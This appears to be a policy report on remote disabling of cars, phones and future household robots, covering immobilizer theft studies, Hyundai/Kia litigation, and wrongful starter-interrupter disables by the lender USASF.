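# Remote disabling of robots: lessons from car immobilizers, loan starter interrupters and phone locks

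## What remote disabling is, and how it can fail

Remote disabling means sending a command from a distance to stop a device from working or starting. Phones, cars and some household machines already have this function. Owners use it against thieves, lenders use it against borrowers who miss payments, and manufacturers use it to restrict or end a service. Domestic and humanoid robots could have it too, so the record of these older devices is useful to anyone designing or regulating robots.

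The consequences of remote disabling depend on what the device is doing when the command arrives. If a lender disables a parked car overnight, it won't start in the morning. The driver may miss work or a medical appointment, which is serious, but the stop itself doesn't injure anyone. If a household robot is told to stop while carrying a pan of hot oil or helping a frail person stand up, halting could burn or drop the person. A two-legged robot that loses power may also fall. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) makes the same point about industrial robots, whose physical actions can be interrupted partway through, creating new risks. Engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition a machine should be in after it stops, so that the stop hurts no one. A parked car is already in a safe state, but for a robot somebody has to work one out for each task.

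### The five parts of a remote disable

Any remote disabling system has five parts: a person or company authorized to give the order, a trigger, a channel that carries the order, a component that enforces it, and a way to restore the device.

A contract or statute determines who has the authority to disable a device, but the system can check only a password, a key or an account. Under the smartphone law in the State of California's *2017 California Code* (2017), for example, only an "authorized user", or someone that user has chosen, may switch off the required anti-theft lock. But the phone cannot distinguish that user from an intruder who has the password.

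A person can trigger remote disabling, or software can trigger it when a condition is met. Starter interrupters, which lenders or dealers install so they can remotely stop a car from starting, allow both. *Starter Interrupters Expose Lenders to SCRA Risks* (2014), by the law firm Orrick, explains that a creditor can trigger one by hand after a borrower falls behind, or use a program that tracks payments and disables the car when a scheduled payment does not arrive. The automatic method is cheap and consistent, but a bookkeeping error can disable a car because nobody checks the decision first.

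Most consumer devices receive the disabling command through a company's servers and a mobile network or home internet connection. In vehicles this system is called telematics, and the company also uses it to locate the vehicle. California's law requires the phone lock to work only "once initiated and successfully communicated to the smartphone", and a phone that is switched off or out of coverage cannot receive the command. Delay is also a problem, and a ten-second lag matters far more for a moving robot arm than for a parked car. Gill-Lakhowal advises operators to document how quickly a withdrawal of authority reaches the actuator, the motor or other part that does the physical work.

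A component in the device then has to carry out the order, which may be a software lock screen, a brake, a security chip, or a relay (an electrically operated switch) in a starter circuit. "Stop" can mean several things. Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, uses three stop categories from an electrical safety standard. Category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 brings the arm to a controlled stop and then removes power, and category 2 stops the arm but keeps the power on so that the arm holds its position.

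Restoration is easy to neglect, although it determines how much harm a mistaken disable does. California requires that an authorized user who gets a phone back be able to reverse the lock. Creditors often give borrowers emergency codes that bypass a starter interrupter, but Orrick notes consumer complaints that the codes expire or do not work. A robot that starts moving again the moment a lock lifts could hit somebody. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one.

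### What "hardware-level" adds

A hardware-level disable is one that a physical part, such as a relay, brake or security chip, enforces, so that changing the main software does not remove it. The term describes only the enforcing part. Such a disable is useful because it resists circumvention, which means getting a disabled device, or its parts, back into use without permission. For example, erasing a stolen device and reinstalling its software does not make it usable if a separate chip still keeps it from starting. California's law also requires resistance to circumvention. Once enabled, the lock must withstand a factory reset or a return to an older operating system, but manufacturers may use software, hardware or both to achieve this.

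The disabling hardware does not verify that an order is legitimate. A relay opens when it receives the right signal from a server, so whoever controls the server controls the relay. That could be a clerk working from wrong records, a former employee whose password still works, or an intruder. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, sued the loan servicer USASF Servicing, alleging that it had incorrectly disabled borrowers' cars at least 7,500 times. The alleged errors were in the orders, so a more tamper-resistant relay would not have prevented them, and it would have left borrowers fewer ways to get around them.

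Hardware can limit a bad command only if designers give it a condition to check independently. For instance, a circuit could block a disable command while a vehicle is moving. The 2023 Machinery Regulation similarly requires the control systems of autonomous mobile machines to perform their safety functions by themselves, even when a remote supervisor is giving the orders.

### Five purposes

People use "kill switch" for at least five different things. These differ in who gives the order and why, and so in how fast the device should stop.

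| Purpose | Who gives the order | Usual trigger | How urgent is the stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person near the machine | Immediate danger | Fractions of a second can matter |
| Theft lock | The owner, or a lock acting automatically | Loss of the device, or a missing key | Before the thief can use or sell it |
| Payment lock | A lender or loan servicer | A missed payment | Not urgent |
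| Maker's restriction or end of service | The manufacturer | End of support, a dispute over terms, business failure | Rarely urgent |
| Order from a public authority | A court, police force or regulator, often through a company | A crime, a legal breach or a public danger | Depends on the order |

An emergency stop halts dangerous motion at once. ISO (2006), the international standards body, requires that a single human action start it, through a control operated by hand, so it is not normally a remote disable. The person pressing the button can see the machine, whereas a distant lender or manufacturer usually cannot.

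Theft locks are meant to make a stolen device useless. The Australian Government's *Vehicle Standard (Australian Design Rule 82/00)* (2006) describes engine immobilizers as devices that prevent a vehicle from "being driven away powered by its own engine". A factory immobilizer electronically keeps the engine from running unless it recognises the key, and it needs no outside message to do this. The phone equivalent, an activation lock, ties the phone to its owner's account so that nobody else can set it up again after erasing it.

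A payment lock is a remote restriction that a lender places on a financed device when the borrower falls behind. *Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust* (Atta-Krah, 2016) describes the version used in cars, the starter interrupter, which lets a lender disable the ignition remotely and, with satellite positioning, find the car for repossession. The mechanism resembles a theft lock, but it acts against a person who lawfully has the car and who may be right about whether the payment went through. That person, unlike a thief, needs a warning and a way to dispute the order.

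Manufacturers can also disable products they have already sold. Crootof (2019) observes in *The Internet of Torts* that companies can now alter or deactivate household items remotely and automatically. Sometimes a company closes a server and every product that depends on it stops working, without anyone having made a decision about a particular customer.

Public authorities may want to use a lock that someone else built for another purpose. California's phone law addresses this by making government requests to interrupt communications through the lock subject to a separate statute.

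One component can serve all five purposes, which is how people come to confuse them. A stop function that a manufacturer installs for safety could later be used to collect debts. Gill-Lakhowal separates withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard, and adds that a safe action can still be unauthorized. If the household robot's owner has missed a payment, the robot has lost permission to work but has not become dangerous, so it can put down the pan and finish helping the person to their feet before it stops.

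### Wrongful and failed activation

A disable can go wrong in two main ways. In a wrongful activation, it takes effect when the rules or the contract do not allow it, perhaps because of a billing error, a stolen password or a former partner who still has access to the account. In a failed activation, a properly ordered disable does not take effect, perhaps because the device is out of coverage or the part that enforces the disable has broken. Efforts to reduce one often increase the other. If a company requires a second employee to confirm every order, it will catch some mistakes but also delay some stops that should go ahead.

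Robots need a further check, because a proper order to disable one can take effect and still injure someone. Whether a humanoid can stop safely depends on what it is doing at the time. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?"

### When the signal disappears

Designers also have to decide what a device does when it loses contact with the people authorized to disable it. It can keep working until it receives an order to stop, or it can stop unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run.

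If a device keeps working when it loses its network connection, honest users will not notice an outage. However, a stolen or dangerous device beyond the network's reach will also keep working, which is a failed activation. A device that stops by default when it loses its connection avoids this problem but allows wrongful activations. A server fault, a lapsed internet contract or the manufacturer's bankruptcy can disable a machine whose owner has done nothing wrong.

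Some devices shut down unless they keep receiving a signal or code, and they differ in how long they wait. The rescue robot in *Athena* (2026) has a wireless emergency stop that cuts power if no message arrives within 300 milliseconds. CBS News reported that many starter interrupters require the borrower to enter a new code each month, which the dealer provides after an on-time payment. A machine that needs a monthly code can go a week without coverage, but it can also keep running for weeks after it is stolen. A 300-millisecond limit makes sense where a heavy machine could crush someone, but it would be intolerable in a home with patchy wireless coverage.

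The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) required machines under wireless control to stop automatically when they lost communication. The 2023 Regulation instead requires that a communication failure not lead to a hazardous situation, which allows for machines that are more dangerous when they halt abruptly. It still requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop if no validation signal arrives within a set time. A machine can also stop without cutting power. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid that responded to a lost signal by standing still under power.

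Starter interrupters take a middle course by preventing the next start without stopping a moving car. A robot could likewise finish its current task and then start no new ones. This would suit a payment lock better than an emergency, where the current task may itself be dangerous.

### An invented example

When few devices need stopping, even a low error rate can mean that most stops are wrongful. In a hypothetical example, a company has 100,000 robots in people's homes, and in one year 50 of them need stopping because of theft or a dangerous fault. In the same year, wrongful activation stops 0.1 percent of the fleet, or 100 robots. Even if all 50 proper orders succeed, two thirds of the year's 150 stops are wrongful.

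More generally, let *N* be the number of robots, *p* the share that need stopping, *f* the share of proper orders that fail, and *w* the rate of wrongful activation. Then:

- rightful stops = *N* × *p* × (1 − *f*)
- wrongful stops ≈ *N* × *w*

*N* appears in both lines, so a larger fleet does not improve the ratio of rightful to wrongful stops. In the example, *p* is 0.05 percent. Even if every proper order worked, the company would have to reduce *w* below 0.05 percent for rightful stops to outnumber wrongful ones. If one proper order in five failed, there would be 40 rightful stops and 100 wrongful ones.

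The number of wrongful stops also depends on the period the rate covers. If the 0.1 percent applied to each monthly payment check, the company would face about 1,200 wrongful stops a year. Errors can also happen all at once, which an average doesn't show. A single server breach that disabled the whole fleet would stop as many robots as a thousand years of ordinary errors at 0.1 percent a year.

Remote disabling may be worth having even if wrongful stops outnumber rightful ones two to one, because one robot with a dangerous fault may do more harm than 100 inconvenient stops. It is harder to justify if the 50 rightful stops only help collect debts and one of the 100 wrongful stops leaves a disabled person without help.

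### Four questions

Car immobilizers, phone locks and robot stop functions have little in common technically, but four questions apply to all of them.

Measuring the reliability of remote disabling requires both the number of errors and the number of opportunities for error. *Athena*'s developers switched their wireless stop 1,000 times in each of five settings, including through a building wall, and it worked reliably throughout. The CFPB alleged 7,500 incorrect disables, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of cars and the period involved.

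**How do people get round it?** A lock may stop a thief using a device but leave its parts worth selling. The effort needed to get round the lock also matters, since a method that needs a specialist workshop has different effects from one that any buyer can use.

Both intruders and people with valid access can misuse remote disabling. The CFPB alleged that USASF disabled cars at least 1,500 times after explicitly promising the borrowers that it would not.

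**Who is liable?** Different parties may bear the loss from a wrongful stop, a failed stop and a rightful stop that injures someone. Crootof warns that remote interference can damage property and injure people when a car, alarm or implanted medical device suddenly stops working. She says contract and tort law largely shield the companies responsible, and she argues for expanding their civil liability.

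## Factory engine immobilizers and car theft

Economists and criminologists have measured how engine immobilizers affect car theft in several countries, using records that go back to the 1980s. Immobilizers are also a useful contrast to remote disabling, because nobody operates them from a distance.

### How the key and the car recognise each other

*The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) describes the usual immobilizer design. A small radio chip in the key, called a transponder, transmits a weak signal carrying an encrypted code. A receiver near the ignition lock picks up the signal, and the car's electronics check the code against the expected one. If the two match, the engine can start. Otherwise the immobilizer keeps two or more circuits disconnected, typically those for the ignition or the fuel pump. This defeats hot-wiring, which thieves commonly used before immobilizers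 to start cars without a key.

Later designs use a cipher, a calculation that depends on a secret number stored in both the key and the car. The car sends the key a new number each time, and the key returns the result of the calculation. The car checks this result to confirm that the key holds the right secret, which the key never transmits.

The exchange uses no server, mobile network or customer account. A lender with wrong records therefore cannot trigger an immobilizer, and an intruder who breaks into a manufacturer's servers cannot use immobilizers to stop a whole fleet. Owners can still lock themselves out by losing or breaking a key, but that affects one car at a time. However, an immobilizer does not help the owner once a thief has the key.

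### The European mandate as an experiment

Simple comparisons of cars with and without immobilizers are misleading. Cars with immobilizers tend to be newer, newer cars have better security in other ways, and the risk of theft changes as a car ages. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) avoided this problem by using a change in the law. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring an immobilizer in every new passenger car from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with immobilizers rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998. The rule applied to new cars whatever their risk of theft, so the researchers could compare a Volkswagen Golf built just before immobilizers became standard with one built just after.

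The two economists obtained records of every car theft in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 and analyzed 24 common models. They left out models that gained an immobilizer as part of a major redesign, since the redesign itself might have affected theft. They then compared theft rates by year of manufacture, allowing for the model, the car's age and the year of the theft.

Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that a standard immobilizer lowered a car's risk of theft by 72 percent relative to cars without one. This gap overstates the benefit to society, because some thieves who gave up on protected cars stole unprotected ones instead. To measure this effect, which criminologists call displacement, they compared unprotected cars before and after protected versions of the same model went on sale. They estimated that theft of the unprotected cars rose by 26 percent. Subtracting 26 from 72 leaves a net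 reduction of 46 percent, which they summarize as "some 50 percent".

These percentages are approximate because the study measured theft rates on a logarithmic scale. The net coefficient of −0.46 works out to a reduction of about 37 percent, since *e* to the power −0.46 is about 0.63. *The engine immobiliser* (2016), the journal version of the same study, gives 40 percent. With the working paper's standard error of 0.14, the estimate is compatible with a net fall of anywhere from about a sixth to about a half.

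Theft fell most for the cheapest cars. Converted to exact percentages, the working paper's estimates show a fall of about half for city and economy cars and a little over a quarter for compact and mid-size cars. For executive cars, represented by the BMW 5-series and the Mercedes E-class, the estimated fall was 15 percent, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that the effect varied because different kinds of thieves steal different cars. Someone who wants a joyride or a lift home takes an inexpensive car from the street and gives up if it won't start. Professionals prefer expensive cars and will work harder to get them.

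The journal version also calculates that 34 cars need an immobilizer, at 50 euros each, to avert one theft. That makes 34 × 50 = 1,700 euros per theft averted. The number of cars can be reconstructed from two figures in the working paper, an annual theft rate of 0.5 percent before immobilizers became standard and an average car life of 14.5 years:

- thefts averted per immobilizer = 0.005 × 0.40 × 14.5 = 0.029
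- immobilizers per theft averted = 1 ÷ 0.029 ≈ 34

The working paper estimated that immobilizers were more effective, which put the cost at 1,500 euros per theft prevented. It cites estimates that a vehicle theft costs society 5,000 to 12,000 euros, so the mandate was well worth its cost on either figure.

Whether immobilizers are worth their cost depends on how common theft is. If thieves took one car in 2,000 each year instead of one in 200, preventing a theft would cost 17,000 euros, more than the theft itself. The same reasoning applies to theft locks on household robots, which are kept indoors and may be harder to steal than a parked car. The calculation also assumes that using the lock costs honest owners nothing. That is reasonable for a device that only requires the driver to take out the key, but a lock that wrongly disabled even a small share of robots would add a cost that the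 Dutch figures leave out.

### American, British and Australian evaluations

The American evidence points to a larger effect. A 1984 federal law required manufacturers to mark the parts of car models with high theft rates, but let them apply for an exemption if they fitted an equally effective anti-theft device. General Motors cars made up 54 percent of new-car thefts in 1985, and from 1986 the company gradually added immobilizers to its most-stolen models. Farrell used records of 141,385 thefts to compare these models with similar American cars without immobilizers.

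| Thefts per 1,000 new cars | 1983–88 | 1992–95 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors models that gained immobilizers | 9.53 | 2.09 | −78% |
| Comparison models | 4.46 | 4.30 | −4% |

Relative to the comparison models, theft fell by 77 percent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though General Motors had picked models with unusually high theft rates, which often drop by themselves. The rate for these models had been high for six years and then nearly halved between 1988 and 1989, while the comparison group's rate changed little.

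The data cover only thefts in a car's first model year, so they cannot show whether thieves turned to older cars. Theft rates for Chryslers and Hondas rose as General Motors and Ford protected their high-risk models, and Farrell thinks the likely cause was thieves switching to other makes.

Farrell also concludes that immobilizers caused the entire 80 percent decline in US vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020, which is harder to establish. An earlier study by Fujita and Maxfield judged that immobilizers had spread too slowly to account for the decline, which had reached 49 percent by 2007. Farrell replies that manufacturers protected the most-stolen models first, so a small number of immobilizers had a large effect. But Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that only about a third of American cars had an immobilizer by 2010. If each immobilizer cut the risk of theft by 78 percent and nothing else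 changed, that third of the fleet must have accounted for about 63 percent of all thefts beforehand to explain the 49 percent decline.

Brown's *Effectiveness of Electronic Immobilization* (2004) examined Home Office figures on car theft in Britain from 1998 to 2001, which separate stolen cars that were recovered, often after a joyride, from those that were not, usually because someone had sold them or broken them up for parts. Brown concluded that immobilizers had affected joyriding but saw signs that professional thieves had found new methods. Farrell's review of the British research reports that some theft shifted to older cars in the first few years. The review also describes a dispute over the size of the effect. A 2015 Home Office paper credited immobilizers with only half of the fall in car theft in England and Wales, partly because theft began to fall before the devices were thought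 to have arrived. Farrell responds that manufacturers were already fitting them to high-risk cars in the late 1980s.

Australia made immobilizers compulsory in new cars in 2001. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime prevention programs, classes them as "Effective" based on a 2001 study by Potter and Thomas. They compared theft rates for models with and without standard immobilizers, mostly between 1990 and 2000, and found a statistically significant reduction in theft. Of the stolen vehicles in their data, 10,286 had an immobilizer and 106,620 did not. They did not test whether thieves had moved to less secure cars, and they did not account for cases where theft was already falling before immobilizers were introduced.

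Later Australian data showed that some theft shifted to older vehicles, particularly among stolen cars that were never recovered. But theft of older cars fell along with theft of new ones. Farrell attributes this to a national program that retrofitted immobilizers to older vehicles. Western Australia had begun subsidizing retrofits in 1997 and made them compulsory in 1999.

The displacement of theft to cars without immobilizers shrinks as owners scrap those cars. Twenty years after the first immobilizers appeared, almost 90 percent of Dutch cars had one, which left thieves with few easy alternatives. Van Ours and Vollaard expect displacement to take longer to shrink where immobilizers are optional. Household robots are new enough that manufacturers can avoid much of this displacement by including a theft lock from the first models onward.

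### How thieves got round immobilizers

Van Ours and Vollaard cite reports that immobilizers meeting the European standard were close to impossible to overcome in their early years, so most thieves stole the key from a home, restaurant or showroom, while others hauled the car away on a truck. Thieves began to defeat immobilizers with electronic tools only about ten years after the device was introduced. This took preparation and technical knowledge, which put it beyond most occasional thieves. In the Dutch data, the average immobilizer remained about equally effective in cars built up to ten years after it became standard.

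Security researchers published weaknesses in several of the ciphers used in car keys. In *Vehicle immobilization revisited*, Bokslag examined another part of the immobilizer systems in a Peugeot, a Fiat and an Opel and found the protection completely broken in two of them. The third, derived from a 1995 design, had no obvious weaknesses, but Bokslag still advised the manufacturer to replace it. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded the High Court in London to temporarily bar academics from publishing a paper about a weakness in a cipher that it and other carmakers used. The company argued that publication would help thieves, while the researchers argued that the public had an interest in knowing about the weakness. The paper appeared in 2015.

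Secrecy could delay criminals, but it could not fix the cars already on the road. Manufacturers instead improved the immobilizers in new models, in what Farrell calls an arms race. General Motors replaced its first system after people found weaknesses in it, and a later version designed to be tamper-proof could still be tampered with. British industry standards went through six generations of immobilizer between 1993 and 2014.

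Robot designers would face a similar difficulty with a hardware-level lock. If its cipher sits in a chip that nobody can alter, a thief cannot weaken the cipher, but the manufacturer cannot fix it either. If the chip accepts updates, the manufacturer can fix the cipher, but whoever controls the updates can also change the lock.

### The Hyundais and Kias without immobilizers

The United States never required immobilizers in all new cars, and Hyundai and Kia continued to sell many models without them. *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025) cites a report that found that only 26 percent of the Hyundai and Kia vehicles sold in the US in 2015 had an immobilizer, compared with 96 percent of other manufacturers' vehicles. The affected models date from 2011 to 2022, and Carrier Management (2023) put the number of affected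 vehicles at 14.3 million.

Thieves found a quick way to start these cars without a key, and videos of it spread on social media. In Minneapolis and Saint Paul, thefts of Hyundais and Kias rose from 384 in 2021 to 3,293 in 2022. Many of the thieves were young people seeking status among their peers. Immobilizers had deterred casual offenders like these in the Netherlands and Britain. In Minneapolis, the authorities tied the 2022 thefts to five homicides, 13 shootings, 36 robberies and 265 motor vehicle accidents.

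The most recent figures from Saint Paul suggest that the wave has receded without ending:

| Year | Hyundais and Kias as a share of all vehicles stolen in Saint Paul |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.8% |
| 2021 | 5.0% |
| 2022 | 30.5% |
| 2023 | 33.5% |
| 2024 | 21.8% |
| 2025 | 22% |

In 2023 the companies began offering a free software update for many of the cars. About 20 percent of the vehicles could not take it, so the companies offered their owners a zinc-reinforced protector for the ignition cylinder. Saint Paul's figures are a poor measure of how well the update worked. The companies' share of stolen cars fell by about a third in the year after the campaign began, but a fading social media trend could have had the same effect, and the share also depends on how many other cars thieves take. In 2025 the share was still more than four times its 2021 level, so the update at least did not bring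 thefts back to where they had been.

The companies said the update blocked the method shown in the videos, but the states alleged that thieves could bypass it and often did. Fortune (2025) described a Minnesota man whose car was stolen nine times, seven of them after a software fix. His case may not be typical, but it illustrates why the states demanded a physical part for every affected car.

Under the settlement that 35 attorneys general announced in December 2025, Hyundai and Kia must offer the protector free to owners of all eligible vehicles, including those who already have the update. Owners have one year from receiving notice to get it fitted, and Fortune expected the repairs to run from early 2026 to early 2027. The companies also agreed to put immobilizers in all future vehicles sold in the United States. The protector makes the ignition harder to reach but, unlike an immobilizer,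 does not make the car check for an authorized key.

### Liability for leaving a lock out

Hyundai and Kia were sued for selling cars without immobilizers, not for wrongly disabling cars. Leaving out every disabling function therefore does not remove a robot manufacturer's legal risk.

The December 2025 settlement requires Hyundai and Kia to pay up to $4.5 million to owners whose cars thieves damaged and another $4.5 million towards the states' investigation costs. California's attorney general called the omission of immobilizers "illegal" in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*. The companies did not admit further liability, according to the Daily Journal's *Kia, Hyundai agree to $9M multistate settlement over theft technology* (2025).

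Owners had brought their own class action, which ended in a $145 million settlement. Two objectors argued that it was too small or shortchanged owners who had not suffered a theft. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected their arguments on January 8, 2026, according to Clough's *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement* (2026). One objector then petitioned the Supreme Court. Hagens Berman's *Hyundai / Kia Car Theft Defect Class-Action Lawsuit* (2022), a page that the owners' lawyers have since updated, records that the court returned the petition on October 6, 2026 because of defects in its form and allowed 60 days to refile it.

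Several hundred insurers are still trying to recover more than $1 billion that they say they owe drivers for stolen or damaged cars. Carrier Management reported that Judge James Selna let their case proceed in November 2023, finding sufficient arguments that the missing anti-theft devices had made the thefts foreseeable. Foreseeability matters because the obvious defense is that the thieves caused the losses. *Insurer Rips Hyundai's Early Exit Bid In Theft Bellwether Trial* (Chiem, 2026) described preparations for a test trial in May 2026 of one insurer's claims against Hyundai's American subsidiary.

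The Korean parent companies argued that American courts had no jurisdiction over them, since their US subsidiaries took ownership of the cars in Korea and handled the imports. On September 14, 2026, the Ninth Circuit reinstated the claims of about 200 insurers against the parents, although it sent one part of the jurisdiction question back to the lower court. According to *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* (Santiago, 2026), the judges cited the companies' decision to fit immobilizers as standard to the same models in Canada, where the law has required them in new vehicles since 2007. A robot manufacturer that installed theft locks only where the law required them could expect lawyers elsewhere to make the same comparison.

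Cities and crash victims have also persuaded appeals courts to let their claims against Kia and Hyundai continue. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that cities in Ohio and Wisconsin had sufficiently alleged negligence and that the companies owed them a duty of ordinary care, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities’ Negligence Claims* (2025). Three months later the Sixth Circuit revived two lawsuits over accidents that car thieves had caused. The majority reasoned that a jury could conclude that the companies should have known of decades of data linking car theft to accidents, because those data had prompted the federal anti-theft standards that applied to them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Confront Claims in Car Theft Casualty Lawsuits* (2025). Both panels were divided, and neither found the companies liable.

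It is not yet clear that leaving out the immobilizers cost Hyundai and Kia more than it saved. At the Dutch study's price of 50 euros each, equipping 14.3 million cars would have cost about 715 million euros. The companies estimate that fitting the ignition protectors to all eligible vehicles could cost more than $500 million, and the settlements with owners and states add about $154 million. These costs are about the same size as the saving, though the comparison is rough because immobilizers may have become cheaper by the 2010s and many owners will never bring their cars in for the repair. The insurers are seeking more than either the saving or these costs.

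## Starter interrupters in subprime car loans

A starter interrupter can immobilize a car as fully as a factory immobilizer, but a lender decides when it acts. Lenders use the device mainly with subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit histories. Many of these borrowers buy from "buy here, pay here" dealers, who sell older cars and lend buyers the money for them. American courts and regulators have examined enough cases to show how payment locks go wrong, and the largest case involved thousands of cars.

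### From a missed payment to a disabled car

Weil's *Auto Controllers* traces the starter interrupter to On Time, which Payment Protection Systems sold in the late 1990s. A computer about the size of a wallet controlled a switch between the ignition and the starter motor. It held a payment schedule and a list of codes, and the borrower received a code with each payment. If the borrower did not enter a code in time, a light or sound gave a warning, and the computer then cut off the starter. The lender did not have to send anything to the car. On Time's creator estimated in August 1999 that 15,000 to 20,000 were on the road.

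In the mid-2000s manufacturers added satellite positioning and a wireless modem to starter interrupters. Lenders could then find a car and disable it at any time from a website, and later from a phone app. They could also set a boundary on a map, and the car would not start outside it. PassTime, one of the manufacturers, had sold 1.5 million devices by 2013. One debt collector, who could track the cars of 880 borrowers, told The New York Times about disabling a car by phone while shopping at Walmart.

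Usually, the device first beeps or flashes lights around the payment date. If no payment arrives, the lender blocks the starter, and the borrower finds out the next time they try to drive. After the borrower pays, a remote command or a code that the borrower types in enables the starter again. The emergency codes that lenders provide usually work for 24 hours, according to Atta-Krah. If the borrower still does not pay, the lender can repossess the car.

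By 2014 about two million American vehicles had a starter interrupter, and lenders used the device in about a quarter of subprime car loans, according to Times figures cited by Orrick. Weil, writing several years later, puts the number at more than two million drivers. Weil also cites a Mother Jones estimate that about 70 percent of subprime car loans involved a "payment assurance" device in 2016. That estimate includes location trackers that cannot disable a car, so it can't be compared directly with the 2014 share.

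### The lenders' case

Lenders argue that the device lets people finance cars they otherwise could not. Someone with bad credit may need a car to get to work, and a lender that can recover the car cheaply can take the risk. Orrick contends that many such borrowers could not get a car loan without starter interrupters. According to an industry white paper that CBS News cites in *Why the repo man can remotely shut off your car engine*, the devices also let buyers make smaller down payments.

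The device may also spare borrowers a repossession. In KCUR's *Your Car Won't Start. Did You Make The Loan Payment?*, the industry lawyer Tom Hudson calls it "much more consumer friendly". A borrower can get a disabled car running again by paying what is due, without also having to pay a fee and collect the car from a repossession yard.

PassTime, which sells the device, claims that its technology cut late payments from nearly 29 percent to roughly 7 percent, a figure that Slashdot's *Miss a Payment?* quotes from the Times. Without a comparison group, we can't separate the device's effect from that of other changes in lending. The device plausibly makes people pay sooner, but some of them may be putting the car ahead of rent or medicine, which would still lower the late-payment rate. The experiment on lockable collateral described in the section on financed phones is a better test of whether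 such locks improve repayment.

Critics doubt that borrowers share in the savings. Sophia Romero of Legal Aid of Southern Nevada testified that installing a device did not reduce interest rates. In a 2012 survey of 1,300 dealers, nearly 70 percent of respondents believed the devices let them sell more expensive vehicles with less risk. Atta-Krah objects that a starter interrupter makes a loan safer for the lender without making the borrower more able to repay it. If lenders rely on the device instead of checking a borrower's finances, more people will take on loans they cannot afford.

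These arguments are compatible with the lenders' main claim, because the device could widen access to credit and also lead to more bad loans. Its value to borrowers depends on how many of the additional buyers keep their cars.

### Borrowers' accounts

Mary Bolender of Las Vegas needed to take her ten-year-old daughter to an emergency room one morning in March 2014. The girl had asthma and a fever of 103.5 degrees, but Bolender's van would not start. She was three days behind on her monthly payment, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Miss a payment?* (2014), which reprinted the Times report. Her lender, C.A.G. Acceptance, required more than $389 to let the van start again, and she did not have it, according to the excerpt in Public Citizen's *Collecting debts on cars in the computerized world*.

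Bolender really had missed a payment, so her contract may have allowed the disable. The lender could see her account and her van's location, but could not see that her child was sick. Preventing this kind of harm requires a longer grace period or a working emergency code rather than stricter bookkeeping.

Oscar Fabela Jr., by contrast, was up to date with his payments and had every right to drive his car. Orrick recounts that his creditor wrongly believed he was late and disabled the car while he was at a movie with a date. He and his date spent the rest of the evening finding a way to bypass the device so they could leave the parking lot.

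Location tracking can harm borrowers even when the lender hasn't disabled the car. KCUR describes a woman who left her abusive husband and went to a shelter. Her lender used the device to find and repossess her car, and she feared that her husband would learn where she was from the tow truck company. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, says it asked the CFPB to stop what it considered unfair and abusive use of the devices, including monitoring borrowers' locations.

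The most disputed account comes from T. Candice Smith, who testified to a Nevada legislative committee in 2013. She said she was driving on a Las Vegas freeway the year before when her steering wheel froze and the car shut off. After it rolled to a stop, she and a friend pushed it to the shoulder, where she heard the starter interrupter chirping. Her lender replied that the device could only prevent a car from starting. According to Weil, the lender disabled Smith's car at least four more times, once while she was driving, and later sued her for missing payments that it had received but not credited.

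Manufacturers also deny that the device can stop a moving car. Hudson's law firm made the slightly narrower claim to the Nevada legislature that a *properly installed* device cannot do so. This makes mechanical sense because a starter motor turns the engine only until it runs by itself, so disabling the starter doesn't affect an engine that is already running.

Weil suggests two ways Smith's account could still be true. The device might have been faulty or badly installed. Or the engine might have stalled for some other reason, as engines in cheap used cars sometimes do, and then failed to restart because the lender had blocked the starter. In many cars a stall would also cut the power steering, which might explain why the wheel seemed to freeze. Smith's testimony doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the device was to blame at all.

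The second explanation matters for robots because it does not require the device to malfunction. Blocking only the next start is safe if the machine stops only where its user intends. A car that stalls in a freeway lane needs to restart immediately, and so might a robot that halts halfway down a staircase.

Accounts of these incidents also change in retelling. The Times reported that the van belonging to the asthmatic girl's mother would not start, but Atta-Krah writes that it lost power while she was driving to the emergency room. Reports of cars stopping in traffic therefore need checking against the original testimony before anyone counts them.

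### Wrongful activations at USASF

USASF Servicing collected loan payments for an affiliate, U.S. Auto Sales, a buy here, pay here dealer with 31 dealerships in the Southeast. The CFPB described USASF's procedure in its complaint, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023). The company considered borrowers in default as soon as they missed one payment. For the next four days, the starter interrupter beeped for ten seconds whenever they turned the car on or off. USASF disabled the car on the fifth day unless the borrower had promised to pay.

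The company admitted to the CFPB that it had made the 7,500 or more wrongful disables since 2016 and had also sent false warnings more than 71,000 times. At least 5,200 of the disables affected borrowers who were not in default or had promised to pay. At least another 1,500 broke an explicit promise from USASF. The company attributed the errors to programming mistakes, communication failures between systems, and human error. No intruder or disgruntled employee was involved, unlike in the Texas Auto Center incident described in the next section.

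Such errors could occur when an employee promised not to disable a borrower's car but nobody updated the account, or the instruction never reached the system that controlled the device. The CFPB similarly found that, until December 2021, USASF had no automatic way to tell its repossession contractor that a borrower had paid, promised to pay or filed for bankruptcy.

Some errors may have begun earlier, when USASF miscalculated what borrowers owed. It charged borrowers twice for insurance at least 34,000 times, and the CFPB said this made some of them delinquent and led to repossessions. Any program that checked only the account balance would classify such a borrower as a genuine defaulter, and a second employee confirming the order would see the same wrong balance.

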